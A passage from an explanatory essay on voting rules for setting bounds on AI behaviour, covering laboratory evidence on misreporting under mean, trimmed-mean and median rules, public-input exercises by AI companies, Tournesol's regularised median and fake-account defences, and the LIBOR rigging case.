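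In the two-person example, Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments would remove the first labeller's incentive to lie. If the first labeller is honest, A wins, which is also what the second would have chosen alone, so the first pays nothing and keeps a benefit of 1/2. If the first lies, B wins and the second loses 1/2. The first then gets 3/4 but pays 1/2, which leaves 1/4. The second labeller has to pay 1/4 even when both are honest, because their report changes the choice from B to A and reduces the first labeller's benefit by that amount.

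The argument for payments applies to rules that maximise total benefit, which depend on how strongly people say they feel. Median rules and voting by issue ignore strength, so they don't need payments, but they produce less total benefit. With equal chances for A and B, the two labellers get an expected total of 7/8, compared with 1 under the rule with payments. In the 60–40 population, the median's shortfall is far larger.

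Kleine Buening and colleagues describe a method by Hao and Duan meant to encourage honesty by giving more weight over time to labellers who prove accurate. It suits comparisons that have a right answer, such as which of two summaries contains an error, but not disagreements about where a ceiling should be.

Payments might still help with carelessness. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan model labellers who choose both how hard to work and whether to be honest, because low-effort labels also damage training. A strategyproof vote doesn't reward anyone for comparing two long answers carefully.

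## Laboratory experiments: whether people report truthfully

Nobody can gain by lying under a strategyproof rule, but people may still lie out of confusion, spite or indifference. Economists have run laboratory experiments to see whether they do. They can't observe what people want, so they usually assign each participant a peak and pay them more the closer the group's decision comes to it. Any report that differs from the assigned peak is then a misreport.

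### Exaggeration under the mean

When the mean of the votes decides the result and everyone votes strategically, theory predicts that everyone, except perhaps one person, will vote at one end of the scale or the other. Marchese and Montefiori (2011), in *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting*, tested this by having participants vote on the quantity of a public good. Participants misreported less than predicted, and the results fell between the honest mean and the fully strategic one. The theory assumes that everyone foresees everyone else's vote. Someone who can't may vote less extremely for fear of pushing the mean past the quantity they want.

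Participants in later experiments exaggerated more. Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019), in *Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation*, recruited 135 students at the University of Cyprus and assigned 45 to each of three voting rules. In each of 80 rounds, the students voted in groups of five to choose a whole number from 1 to 100. Each student earned 100 points per round, minus the distance between the group's number and their own peak. Ten randomly chosen rounds paid €1 for every 80 points, and the students earned €15.10 on average, including €5 for taking part.

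The students knew one another's peaks. In each round they had at least 20 seconds to change their votes while a screen showed everyone's current votes and the payoffs those votes would produce. These were good conditions for learning to manipulate a voting rule.

### Trimming extreme reports

The three rules were the mean, the median and a trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest of the five votes and averages the other three. Figure skating trims judges' scores in a similar way. Trimming seems likely to prevent exaggeration, because the most extreme reports no longer count.

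The seven people from our example show why it isn't. If they report honestly and the organiser discards the 10 and the 90, the ceiling is the average of the other five reports, 56. The user at 90 can't raise this by reporting 100. But the developer at 80 can, because the organiser then discards the 100 and keeps the 90, which raises the ceiling to 58. If the developer at 70 also reports 100, the ceiling rises to 64. The organiser discards only one of the two 100s, so the user at 90 can now gain by reporting 100 as well. The people who want low ceilings have the same incentive to report lower numbers. The reports can settle at three 0s and four 100s, which give a ceiling of 60.

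Louis and colleagues prove that this happens in general unless the rule discards everything but the middle report. They look at equilibria that no coalition would want to leave. In these, everyone whose peak is above the outcome reports the top of the scale and everyone whose peak is below it reports the bottom. The outcome is then a median with phantom votes. If n people vote on a scale from 0 to 100 and the organiser discards w reports at each end, the j-th phantom is at

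100(j − w) / (n − 2w),

or at the nearer end of the scale if this number falls outside it. For seven people and one discarded report at each end, the phantoms are at 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Discarding more reports pushes the phantoms outwards, which moves the outcome towards the median peak and away from the centre of the scale. An organiser who trims in order to get moderate decisions may therefore get more extreme ones.

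The table shows the average distances that Louis and colleagues measured, in points on the scale from 1 to 100.

| | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the outcome to the equilibrium prediction | 4.6 | 6.3 | 2.3 |
| From the outcome to the honest outcome | 8.5 | 9.4 | 2.3 |
| From the outcome to the median peak | 17.0 | 13.3 | 2.3 |
| From the outcome to the centre of the scale | 15.6 | 20.3 | 31.1 |
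| From a vote to the voter's peak | 20.3 | 19.5 | 12.5 |
| The same, for the person with the median peak | 17.0 | 14.3 | 2.8 |
| The same, for the two people next to them | 22.5 | 23.6 | 10.4 |
| The same, for the two people with the outermost peaks | 18.7 | 16.8 | 18.6 |

Under the mean and the trimmed mean, most votes were at one end of the scale. Trimming hardly reduced misreporting, but it moved the outcomes closer to the median peak and further from the centre, as predicted. However, the outcomes under these two rules were a mixture of the equilibrium prediction (77% weight) and the outcome of honest voting (23%).

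The median rule produced outcomes very close to those that honest voting would have produced, although many votes were far from honest. The people with the outermost peaks misreported about as much as they did under the mean rule. But the people with the median peak, whose reports usually set the outcome, misreported by less than 3 points.

The gaps between the rules would be smaller in many other groups. Louis and colleagues chose peaks for which the three rules should give different outcomes, and left out groups whose median peak was near the centre, where the rules agree.

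### Dividing a budget

The evidence is more mixed when people vote on several numbers that must add up to a fixed total. In *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, Puppe and Rollmann (2021) had 120 people, mainly students in Karlsruhe, divide 100 units of money among three projects in groups of five. Half the groups used the mean, and the others used a *normalised median*, which takes the median for each project and scales the medians to add up to 100.

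Each group voted with three different sets of peaks. For each set, they played five rounds in which participants knew only their own peaks, and then three in which they knew everyone's. If the gaps between the group's decision and a participant's peak added up to d, that participant earned

10 + 760 / (4 + d)

cents for the round. A perfect match was therefore worth €2. Participants earned €13.98 on average, including €5 for turning up.

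The normalised median isn't strategyproof, because participants can sometimes use the scaling to gain by lying. But in two of the four sets of peaks that Puppe and Rollmann used, one participant had the median peak for all three projects. The medians then add up to 100 without scaling, and it is an equilibrium for all five participants to be honest. In the other two sets, one participant could gain by lying if everyone else was honest.

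| | Mean | Normalised median |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful votes | 6.2% | 19.0% |
| Outcomes identical to the honest one | 0% | 13.5% |
| Efficient outcomes when people knew only their own peaks | 72.8% | 69.4% |
| Efficient outcomes when people knew everyone's peaks | 64.8% | 88.9% |
| Average payoff per round | 33 cents | 39 cents |

Participants quickly learned to misreport under the mean. When they knew only their own peaks, 21% of votes were honest in the first round and only 2% in the fifth. About 36% of all votes under the mean exactly matched the equilibrium report, which usually puts all the money into one project. The figure was only 11% for a set of peaks in which the equilibrium required two of the five people to exaggerate in favour of a project other than their favourite.

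Participants also became less honest over the rounds under the normalised median, even though most of them could not gain by lying. They still earned more under this rule than under the mean. Puppe and Rollmann had chosen the peaks so that both rules would divide the money the same way in the most natural equilibrium. The difference in earnings therefore came from how people actually voted.

Nobody found the profitable lie. In one set of peaks, a participant wanted to divide the money 20, 20 and 60. If everyone was honest, the medians were 10, 10 and 60, which the rule scaled up to 12.5, 12.5 and 75. By reporting 35, 35 and 30, this participant could have lowered the third median to 30. The medians would then have totalled 50, and the rule would have doubled them to 20, 20 and 60. If the others were honest, the lie would have raised the participant's payoff for the round from 32 cents to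 €2.

### Lies that cost nothing

Most misreports under a median rule have no effect. If the other six users are honest, any user except the one at 60 can misreport without changing the ceiling of 60, as long as they stay on their own side of it. Any misreport by the user at 60 changes the ceiling. Rollmann, in *Voting over Resource Allocation*, a doctoral thesis on mean and median voting, points out that such sets of harmless misreports are also equilibria.

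This explains much of what happened under the normalised median. About 19% of the votes were truthful. Another 43% were false but would have done as well as any other vote if the other four people had been honest, and under the same assumption the remaining 38% would have done worse than the best available vote. When participants knew everyone's peaks, those whose reports could set the outcome voted truthfully 42% of the time, compared with 19% for the others. Puppe and Rollmann report that an earlier experiment by Block, in which groups voted on a single number, also found that many people chose harmless lies over equally good honest reports.

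These lies are harmless only if the other reports stay the same. Suppose the affected person at 10 reports 60, which changes nothing at first. If the user at 60 then lowers their report to 55, the ceiling stays at 60, but an honest report from the affected person would have let it fall to 55. Exaggerating outwards is safer, because reporting 0 instead of 10 can hurt this person only if the ceiling falls below 10.

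False reports also make the data unreliable for other uses, such as forecasting future votes or publishing a record of what people want. This can happen even when the median is right, since most of the individual reports could still be false.

The large share of costly misreports suggests that some people misunderstood the rule or didn't try hard. They had little reason to try, since moving the outcome from 40 units away from their peak to 30 earned them only 5 cents more. Some participants also wrote in a questionnaire that they had tried to irritate the others when nobody knew anyone else's peaks.

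### Bad equilibria

A median rule can get stuck at 30 if all seven people report 30, even if none of them wants it, because no single person can move the median. Adding six evenly spaced phantom votes doesn't solve this. Two fall below 30 and four above it, so one person still can't move the ceiling. The mean doesn't get stuck this way, because changing any one report moves it a little.

A rule achieves *secure implementation* if honesty is always a best choice and every equilibrium gives the same outcome as honesty. The median does not meet the second condition. In *Secure Implementation Experiments* (2006), Cason, Saijo and colleagues tested whether the second condition matters by comparing two strategyproof rules, one with many equilibria and one with a single equilibrium. Participants chose their honest strategy more often under the one with a single equilibrium. Both rules used payments,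 so the experiment gives only indirect evidence about median voting.

The direct evidence is more encouraging. In the experiment by Louis and colleagues, the median rule's outcomes were within 2.3 points of the median peak on average, so groups did not get stuck far from it. Under the normalised median, 89% of outcomes were efficient when participants knew everyone's peaks. A bad equilibrium requires people to agree on a number that none of them wants, and they have little reason to do so unless something draws them to it, as a default printed on the form might. If most people copy a suggested ceiling of 30, a person who wants 60 cannot raise the outcome alone.

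### Making honesty obvious

People may also fail to see that honesty is best. Suppose the affected person, who wants a ceiling of 10, considers reporting 50. Honesty leads to a ceiling of 100 if the others all want 100, while the lie leads to a ceiling of 10 if the others all want 10. Seeing that lying never helps requires comparing the two reports while holding the others' reports fixed, and people who have never studied voting rules may not think that way.

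Shengwu Li proposed a stricter standard in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2017). A rule is *obviously strategyproof* if, at any point where a participant might first depart from honesty, the worst possible result of staying honest is at least as good as the best possible result of departing. Participants then don't need to think through what the others might do.

An organiser can run the lowest-report rule this way with a rising clock. The ceiling starts at 0 and rises a point at a time until someone says stop. When the clock reaches 30, a person who wants 50 can stop it and get 30. If they wait, and stop it at 50 if nobody else has, they get a ceiling from 30 to 50, so waiting can't turn out worse than stopping early. A falling clock does the same for the highest-report rule.

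No such procedure exists for the median of three or more people. When a person is the first to face a question whose answer could matter, the others can still settle the outcome by all wanting the same bound, whatever that person answers. So an honest answer might lead to the worst bound on the scale, and a dishonest one to the best. The same argument applies to every order-statistic rule except those that choose the lowest or highest report.

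One other kind of phantom rule does qualify. Suppose all six phantoms are at 40. The organiser can ask everyone whether they want a ceiling above 40, below 40 or exactly 40. If all seven say "above", a clock rises from 40 until someone stops it. If all seven say "below", a clock falls from 40 until someone stops it. Otherwise the ceiling stays at 40. A person who wants 70 can get a ceiling from 40 to 70 by answering "above", and never one higher than 40 by answering anything else.

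All these rules give a single person a lot of power. One person can stop the rising clock at 0, and one person can keep the ceiling at a default of 40. So an organiser who wants honesty to be obvious in Li's sense has to give up majority rule.

Li also found in auction experiments that people followed the honest strategy more often in clock auctions, where the price rises step by step, than in sealed-bid auctions.

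The median rule is usually explained as sorting the reports and picking the middle one. An organiser who keeps the median might explain it better by putting the proof of strategyproofness in everyday language, telling the affected person at 10 something like this: "The other people's reports fix the lowest and highest ceilings you can get. Nothing you report changes those two numbers. You will get the ceiling between them that is closest to your report."

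Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas call such an explanation a *menu description*. They tested menu descriptions of two simple rules in the laboratory and reported both promise and difficulties. In a later experiment with a rule that matches applicants to places, Gonczarowski and colleagues found that many people learned to work out the results correctly without understanding that honesty was their best strategy. Teaching people to calculate a median may therefore not be enough to show them that they should report truthfully.

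Another possibility is to show people the effect of their reports. In the experiment by Louis and colleagues, participants could try out a lie on the screen and see at once that it didn't help. This may be one reason why the people with the median peak were so close to honest, but the task was also simpler than dividing a budget, and participants had 80 rounds of practice. In real negotiations, a live display also makes it easier for participants to threaten or bribe the person whose report sets the bound.

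### Whether people bother to vote

People might not take part if they think their report won't count. One of k voters can always move the mean across a range of 100/k points, but how far one voter can move the median depends on the other votes. If the other votes are all the same, one more may change nothing, while if half are 0 and half are 100, it determines the result.

Puppe and Rollmann (2022), in *Participation in Voting over Budget Allocations*, tested the effect on turnout outside the laboratory. They invited 510 students, in groups of 17, to vote on how their group should divide a €100 donation between a campus bicycle workshop and a campus garden. Half the groups used the mean and half used the median, and nobody was paid for voting.

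Turnout was 29.0% under the mean and 25.9% under the median, a difference that could be due to chance. But the experiment was too small to rule out a substantial effect, since its margin of error allows for turnout up to about 11 percentage points higher under the mean.

Voters seemed to have little idea how much their votes affected the result. Most overestimated their influence, and their estimates did not differ significantly between the two rules. The average vote changed the result by €7.90 under the median and €4.48 under the other rule, although some votes under the median changed nothing. These groups had fewer than five voters on average. In a survey of thousands, a single vote would have almost no effect under either rule.

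Rollmann finds in theoretical work that when voting takes effort, people in the minority are the first to stay away under the median rule, which moves the outcome even further from what they want. If one of the two affected people doesn't vote and the organiser takes the lower of the two middle reports, the ceiling stays at 60, so that person loses nothing by staying away. But if both stay away for this reason, five reports remain and the ceiling rises to 70.

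The students had real preferences about the two projects, and they appear to have been much more honest than people in the laboratory. Only five of the 74 voters under the mean and six of the 66 under the median said they had misreported. Strategic misreporting would have produced more extreme votes under the mean, but the spread of votes did not differ significantly between the rules.

People may not admit to lying, and these voters had no money of their own at stake. They also voted only once, so they couldn't learn from earlier rounds. Lack of experience alone is unlikely to explain their honesty, since nearly four in five laboratory votes under the mean rule were false in the first round.

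The voting rule can also affect whether people accept the result. Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2018), in *Beyond Outcomes*, compared the mean with Median Approval in groups of three. Under Median Approval, each person approves a range of numbers, and the outcome is the number with half of the total approval on each side. Suppose three people approve 0–40, 0–60 and 40–100. Their ranges have a total length of 160, and 80 of this is below 40, so the outcome is 40, which all three approved.

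Both rules lead to the same outcome in theory, and they led to very similar outcomes in the experiment. After each decision, participants could propose a revision, and the experimenters carried out one of the three proposals, chosen at random. Participants could earn the most by proposing their own peak, but they usually proposed something between their peak and the group's decision. They gave the group's decision a weight of about 30% under Median Approval and about 10% under the mean. Participants who had voted for something close to the outcome were less inclined to change it.

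This suggests that a rule that rewards exaggeration may also weaken people's commitment to the result. It's less clear that the ordinary median would do as well as Median Approval, because most people report a number other than the outcome under it.

### From students to organised parties

In the experiment on trimming, moving one round's outcome 10 points closer to a student's peak was worth about 1.6 cents to the student on average, because only ten of the 80 rounds counted for payment. Even so, most students exaggerated under the mean. A developer with revenue at stake, or another organised party, would probably exaggerate at least as much, since it has more to gain and can hire people to work out the best report.

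It is much less reassuring that students failed to find the profitable lie under the normalised median, because a company with a good forecast of the other reports could find it with a short computer program. A rule that is safe only because its weaknesses are hard to spot may fail among experts even if it works in a laboratory.

Under a strategyproof median, expertise should instead make mistakes rarer than among students, because a company's advisers can read the proof and tell it that lying won't help. But organised parties have other reasons to misreport. A developer that wants a ceiling of 80 might report 60 to look responsible to regulators, and a campaign group that wants 20 might report 0 to show its donors that it won't compromise. If neither expects its report to change the ceiling, even a small public-relations benefit makes lying worthwhile. Anonymity removed most such motives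 in the laboratory, and secret reports would weaken them in a real vote.

Participants in the laboratory also could not pay one another or bring in extra voters, either of which can defeat a median rule. An experiment could test these tactics by allowing them.

The experimenters assigned each person a peak and paid them according to the outcome's distance from it, which guaranteed the single-peaked preferences that make honesty safe under the median. The experiments therefore cannot show how many people fear half-answers more than full ones. To learn that, researchers have to ask people about their own preferences.

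## Surveys and systems in use

Outside the laboratory, an organiser has to find out what people really want, and sometimes whether the people exist at all.

### Whether preferences have one peak

Egan's *Do Something Politics and Double-Peaked Policy Preferences* uses specially designed national surveys to show that many Americans have policy preferences with two peaks. When people think current policy handles a problem badly, and there are credible alternatives to its left and right, many want the government to "do something". They prefer both a liberal and a conservative policy to the moderate status quo, so their preferences dip in the middle of the left-right scale.

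A ceiling on medical answers could produce the same pattern. If the current ceiling is 50 and someone is harmed after reading a half-answer, people might prefer either 10 or 90 to 50. Some of them could then gain by lying under a median rule, as the affected person with double-peaked preferences did.

Egan finds that double peaks become more common when outside events make a problem seem more serious. The weeks after an accident may therefore be a bad time to hold a median vote, although demand for one is likely to be greatest then. Double peaks are rarer on issues where people disagree about the goal itself. This is mildly reassuring for AI bounds, because developers and affected people often want different things.

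List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, measured how close groups come to being single-peaked. They look for the largest set of people whose rankings are all single-peaked on one common ordering of the options. If that set has m of the n people, the group's score is

S = m/n.

In the earlier example of 23 voters and three options, 19 voters do not rank C last. With C in the middle, those 19 have single-peaked preferences, so S is 19/23, or 0.83. Majority preferences among all 23 voters still formed a cycle, so a high score does not rule one out.

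The lowest possible score also depends on the number of options. If nobody is indifferent between options, S is at least 2/3 with three options, 1/3 with four and 2/15 with five, so a score of 0.83 is much less impressive with three options than with five. List and colleagues also generated a million random groups choosing among three options. Groups with higher scores were more likely to have an option that would not lose a majority vote to any other.

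Their main data come from Deliberative Polls. The organisers interview a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing papers and bring them together for a weekend. Participants question panels of competing experts and talk in small groups, with moderators who steer them neither towards nor away from agreement. The participants then answer the interview questions again.

Preferences were closer to single-peaked after the weekend than before. The change was larger on issues that had received less public attention and among participants who seemed to have learned more. People did not generally come to agree on what to do, so growing agreement on policy doesn't explain the change.

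List and colleagues suggest that people learn to see a choice as a trade-off along one dimension. In a discussion of energy, for example, they might learn that coal is cheap but dirty, gas is cleaner but more expensive, and wind is the cleanest and most expensive. Someone who cares most about the environment would then rank wind first, gas second and coal last. People may also copy the rankings of politicians they identify with, which needs less thought. The larger increase among those who learned more is evidence that copying is not the whole explanation.

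In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, Rafiee Rad and Roy argue, partly from computer simulations, that the usual view that deliberation produces single-peaked preferences needs qualifying. One difficulty is that people have to agree on what the choice is about. A developer may judge a ceiling on medical answers by how useful the answers are, while an affected person judges it by what a desperate reader could do with them. A weekend of discussion might clarify that difference without removing it.

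The score S also isn't quite the right measure for a vote on a bound, because it allows any ordering of the options. Suppose the options are ceilings of 0, 50 and 100, and everyone ranks 50 last. Nobody ranks 0 last, so all the rankings are single-peaked if 0 goes in the middle, and S is 1. But none of the rankings is single-peaked on the actual scale, where 50 is in the middle.

An organiser could check directly whether preferences are single-peaked by asking a sample of people to rank ceilings of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. Only 16 of the 120 possible rankings are single-peaked, so people answering at random would rarely produce one. Neither Egan's surveys nor the Deliberative Polls asked about ceilings on AI systems, so their results can't replace this check.

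### What AI companies have asked the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults what rules an AI system should follow. Participants used Polis, an online tool where people vote to agree or disagree with short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

Polis sorts voters into groups with similar opinions. The researchers favoured statements with support in every group, scoring each one by roughly the product of the groups' agreement rates. They then removed duplicates, merged similar statements, rewrote the result as a constitution and trained an experimental model on it. Anthropic kept its own constitution for its products, but in 2024 it added a principle on disability rights that came from the exercise.

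This scoring method can reward misreporting. Suppose Polis finds one group of 80 people and another of 20, and 60 people in the first group and 10 in the second support a statement. The statement's score is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. One more supporter in the large group raises the score by 0.006, and one more in the small group raises it by 0.038, six times as much. Polis forms the groups from people's votes, so a participant could gain influence by voting like the minority on statements they don't care about.

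In OpenAI's 2025 collective alignment survey, more than 1,000 people ranked possible answers to the same requests and explained their rankings. OpenAI compared the rankings with its Model Spec and considered changes where the two differed. Its own staff decided to adopt some of these changes.

Neither company used a strategyproof rule to turn opinions into a decision. They needed one less than the organisers of a binding vote would, because they recruited the participants themselves, which makes it hard for an interested company or campaign to pack the sample. People who know that the developer has the last word also have less to gain by lying. For the same reasons, the two exercises can't show how people would behave if their answers determined the result.

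They also dealt with written rules and choices between answers rather than numbers. No published trial appears to have let developers, users and affected people set a bound on an AI system by a median rule. The closest working systems feed strangers' ratings into an algorithm, and their designers have had to plan for people who cheat.

### Tournesol's regularised median

Tournesol is an open-source platform on which volunteers decide which YouTube videos deserve a wider audience. A volunteer picks two videos and moves a slider between −10 and 10 to show which one they would recommend more widely and by how much. Software turns each volunteer's comparisons into scores, puts different people's scores on a common scale, and combines them into a public score for every video. Tournesol uses these scores to recommend videos on its website and, through a browser extension, on YouTube.

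*Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024) describes the software that has run the platform since September 2023. By the time of the paper, over 10,000 active users had made more than 190,000 comparisons of over 35,000 videos. The average video had therefore appeared in only about 11 comparisons, several of which may have come from the same person.

The median gives little protection with so few judgements. If only one person has scored a video, the median is that person's score, so a hostile volunteer can set it freely. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, call a rule *L-Lipschitz resilient* if removing one voter can never change any result by more than L. They prove that neither the mean nor the median meets this condition for any L.

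Their replacement is the *quadratically regularised median*. For scores x₁, …, xₙ, it is the number z that minimises

z²/(2L) + |x₁ − z| + … + |xₙ − z|.

Without the first term this would be the ordinary median, which minimises total distance. The first term penalises any move away from 0, the score of a video that nobody has rated. As in the tug-of-war behind the geometric median, each voter pulls z towards their own score with the same force, here 1, while the penalty pulls z back towards 0 with a force of z/L. The result is either one of the voters' scores or the point where

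z = L × (number of scores above z − number below z).

Suppose L is 0.1, the value Tournesol uses, and nobody has rated a video yet.

1. One volunteer gives it a score of 5. The upward force is 1, so z rises until z/0.1 = 1. The public score is 0.1, where the median would have been 5.
2. If three volunteers instead give it a score of 1, the upward force is 3 and the public score is 0.3.
3. A hostile account then joins the three and gives the video −5. The net upward force falls to 2 and the score to 0.2.
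4. If ten or more volunteers give it a score of 1 and nobody objects, their combined pull is strong enough to bring z all the way to 1.

F hostile voters who join can move a score by at most F × L. An account that switches from one extreme to the other can move it by 2L, because it stops pulling one way and starts pulling the other.

This rule belongs to the family that Moulin described. With n voters, it is the median of their scores and n + 1 phantom votes spaced 2L apart and centred on 0. For three voters and L = 0.1, the phantoms are at −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. If volunteers reported scores directly, and each wanted a video's public score to be as close as possible to their own, nobody could gain by lying.

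The drawback is that the regularised median can differ from a score that every voter agrees on. If three people all give a video a score of 1, the result is 0.3, an inefficient outcome that the ordinary median would have avoided. The ordinary median also protects better against a lone attacker once a few honest people agree. In step 3, it would have stayed at 1 if the organiser took the lower of the two middle reports, whereas the regularised median fell by a third. This drawback disappears as more people vote, because the penalty stays the same while the number of voters counteracting it grows.

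### Favouring agreement

Tournesol doesn't use the regularised median for its final scores. It uses a variant that aims for the 20th percentile instead of the middle, so that a video does well only if most people think it is good. A volunteer whose score is below the public one pulls it down with a force of 1, but one whose score is above it pulls it up with a force of only 1/4. (The formula printed in *Solidago* has the two forces the wrong way round, but the text makes the intention clear.)

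The table compares the rules for volunteers with a full vote each, when L is 0.1.

| Volunteers' scores | Median | Regularised median | Tournesol's variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at 5 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| One at −5 | −5 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Three at 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.075 |
| Three at 1, one at −5 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.025 |
| Fifty at 1, one at −5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Seventy at 1, thirty at −5 | 1 | 1 | −1.25 |

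The last row shows that a 30% minority can pull down a divisive video's score, whereas the median would have matched the majority's rating. This rule resembles the order-statistic rules that require wide agreement before raising a ceiling. One account can lower an unrated video's score four times as far as it can raise it.

Tournesol converts these numbers to a scale from −100 to 100 before displaying them. A score of 0.1 becomes about 10 and a score of 1 becomes 71. The table also treats each volunteer's score as exact, but the software estimates each score's uncertainty, and an uncertain score pulls the public score less strongly when the two are close.

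The truthfulness argument for direct scores doesn't carry over to the whole platform. Suppose a volunteer thinks two videos are excellent but wants one of them to come first. They can claim that it is far better than the other, which may push their own score for the second video below its public score, so that they pull the public score down instead of up. Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021), in *Tournesol*, claimed only approximate strategyproofness for an earlier version of the software.

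*The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) limits the influence of each judgement instead of each account. Its scoring method combines comparisons with direct ratings, and adding or removing a single comparison or rating can change the scores by no more than a fixed amount. A tighter limit makes the scores fit people's judgements less closely. Someone who submits a hundred judgements can have up to a hundred times the influence of someone who submits one, so the limit protects best against occasional errors.

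The same idea could suit a low-turnout vote on a ceiling. Suppose the seven people start from a default of 40 and the organiser lets each pull the ceiling by at most 2 points. Five want more than 46 and two want less, so the net pull is 3 × 2 = 6 points and the ceiling becomes 46. If ten times as many people vote in the same proportions, the ceiling reaches the ordinary median of 60. Whoever picks the default therefore has considerable power in a small vote, but this shrinks to very little as turnout grows.

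### Invented voters

A limit on each account does little if one person can open a thousand accounts. Computer scientists call the use of many false identities a *Sybil attack*. Facebook removed 15 billion fake accounts in two years, according to a figure that Allouah and colleagues cite.

The median resists one liar but not a crowd of invented voters. Suppose an attacker wants to raise the ceiling to c, and a share q of the n genuine reports is below c. If q is at least half, the attacker needs more than

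(2q − 1)n

invented voters who report c or higher, which is a share of more than 1 − 1/(2q) of all the votes.

For the seven people, five reports are below 80, so four invented voters are enough to raise the ceiling from 60 to 80. Raising it to 100 takes eight, because none of the seven wants a ceiling that high. An attacker needs far fewer invented voters, relative to the number of real ones, when the target is popular. In a survey of 1,000 people, if 60% want a ceiling below 70, then 201 invented voters, only 17% of the new total, can raise it to 70.

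A rule that requires wide agreement to loosen a ceiling makes it harder for fake voters to raise the ceiling but easier for them to lower it. Under a 20th-percentile rule, they need about 80% of the vote to set the ceiling higher than any genuine voter wants, but only about 20% to set it lower than any genuine voter wants.

Under some rules, which computer scientists call *false-name-proof*, nobody gains by inventing voters. One example is the rule with every phantom at 40, which sets the ceiling at 40 unless all the reports are on one side of it. If all seven people want more than 40, the ceiling is the lowest report, and someone who wants 90 can't change it by adding a hundred votes for 100. If some want more than 40 and others want less, the ceiling stays at 40 however many votes are added.

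These rules ignore how many people support each position. Suppose everyone wants a ceiling of either 0 or 100, both sides have at least one supporter, and the rule treats all accounts alike. An extra account reporting 100 must not raise the ceiling, or a supporter of 100 would create a fake one. It must not lower the ceiling either, or a genuine supporter of 100 would do better by not voting. So the ceiling is the same however many people are on each side.

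The ceiling is the same whether 999 people want 100 and one wants 0, or 999 want 0 and one wants 100. In at least one of those cases, the total distance from what people want is at least 500 times the minimum. For a vote on AI bounds, this is usually too large a loss. Checking voters' identities looks better, even if the check is imperfect.

### Who gets a full vote on Tournesol

Tournesol starts by checking volunteers' email addresses. It gives full trust to a volunteer who confirms an address from an organisation that is unlikely to hand out many false ones, such as the World Health Organization. It gives no trust for an address from a free provider such as Gmail or Proton, because anyone can open dozens of accounts there.

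In *Tournesol*, Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues (2022) explain why they chose this over the alternatives. Some networks give influence to whoever spends computing power, storage or money, which favours the rich. A system that gives every person exactly one proof of identity would be fairer but is hard to build at scale. They acknowledge that an email rule alone would exclude most people, so volunteers can also vouch that someone else is a real person with only one active account.

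Vouching spreads trust in limited amounts. A fully trusted volunteer who vouches for one person gives that person a trust score of 0.13, on a scale where full trust is 1. If the volunteer vouches for 15 people, each gets 0.04, for a total of 0.6. The software calculates these amounts as if everyone had also vouched for five imaginary people. Without these imaginary vouches, each new vouch would take a larger share of trust away from the people the volunteer had already vouched for, which would discourage vouching.

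Fake accounts can vouch for one another too. Hoang and colleagues prove that, however many accounts a person creates, their vouches can add at most four times their own trust to the combined trust of everyone else. A dishonest volunteer with full trust can therefore control at most five votes' worth of trust, including their own. With L at 0.1, that can move a score by up to 0.5 in the final step.

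Untrusted volunteers still have some say, because Tournesol's users asked for that. The software gives each untrusted account a small vote on a video, but limits the total extra voting power to 2 plus a tenth of the combined trust of everyone who rated it. Suppose 30 fully trusted people give a video a score of 2, and an attacker then uses a thousand untrusted accounts to lower the score. Those accounts get 5 votes in total, which reduces the public score from 0.75 to 0.25, or from 60 to 24 on the displayed scale. Under a plain median with equal votes, the attacker could have chosen any score.

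An account can also affect the result before the final step, because the software uses up to 100 of the most active volunteers with some trust to set the common scale for everyone else. Limits like the one on the final score apply there too, but the 0.1 in the formula doesn't cover everything one account can do.

Privacy is a harder problem. Volunteers may rate a video privately, for instance if the video criticises their employer, but a private rating gets only half a vote because outsiders can't audit it. In a vote on AI bounds, secret reports make it harder to bribe or punish the person whose report sets the result. The organiser would have to choose between that protection and letting the public check for fake voters, unless it could find an auditor all sides trust.

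Tournesol's managers also decide by hand which email domains to trust. This gives them modest power over video recommendations, but it would matter a great deal in a vote on AI bounds. Developers and university staff have addresses from recognised institutions, while a person who fears what a model tells a violent relative may have only a free one. If affected people are trusted less, their reports count for less, and a rule meant to keep out fake voters shifts the bound towards what the developers prefer.

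### Evidence from use

Hoang and colleagues tested the software on simulated data, with 30 users and 50 videos in each of 100 runs. Hostile users scored videos opposite to the honest users' general view. When most users were honest, looser limits on each account's influence produced more accurate scores, because tighter limits also held back honest people. An organiser therefore has to guess how many attackers to expect before choosing the limit L. The simulated attackers used a fairly simple strategy, and real ones could concentrate on videos with few ratings.

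The evidence from the real Tournesol platform is thin. Several active users told its developers that the new software interpreted their comparisons better, but nobody surveyed users systematically. There appear to be no recorded attacks on the platform. This may be because the defences work, or because few people have had enough to gain from moving a score on a platform with some 10,000 active users.

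Larger systems attract more attempts at manipulation. On X, formerly Twitter, users write notes that add context to misleading posts and vote on which notes to show. Hoang and colleagues cite press claims that disinformation groups have infiltrated this system and coordinate their votes. Such groups would probably be at least as interested in a vote on what a widely used AI model may say about elections or weapons.

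### How banks rigged LIBOR

The best-documented case of organised misreporting involves LIBOR, an interest rate used to set payments on contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. Every working day, each bank on a panel reported the rate at which it believed it could borrow from other banks. For most of the period that regulators investigated, the dollar panel had 16 banks. The administrator discarded the four highest and four lowest reports and averaged the other eight.

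In June 2012 Britain's Financial Services Authority fined Barclays £59.5 million for misconduct over LIBOR and a similar European rate. Barclays traders held contracts whose value depended on these rates, and they asked the colleagues who submitted the bank's figures to raise or lower them. The regulator counted at least 173 requests about the dollar rate between January 2005 and May 2009, some passed on from traders at other banks.

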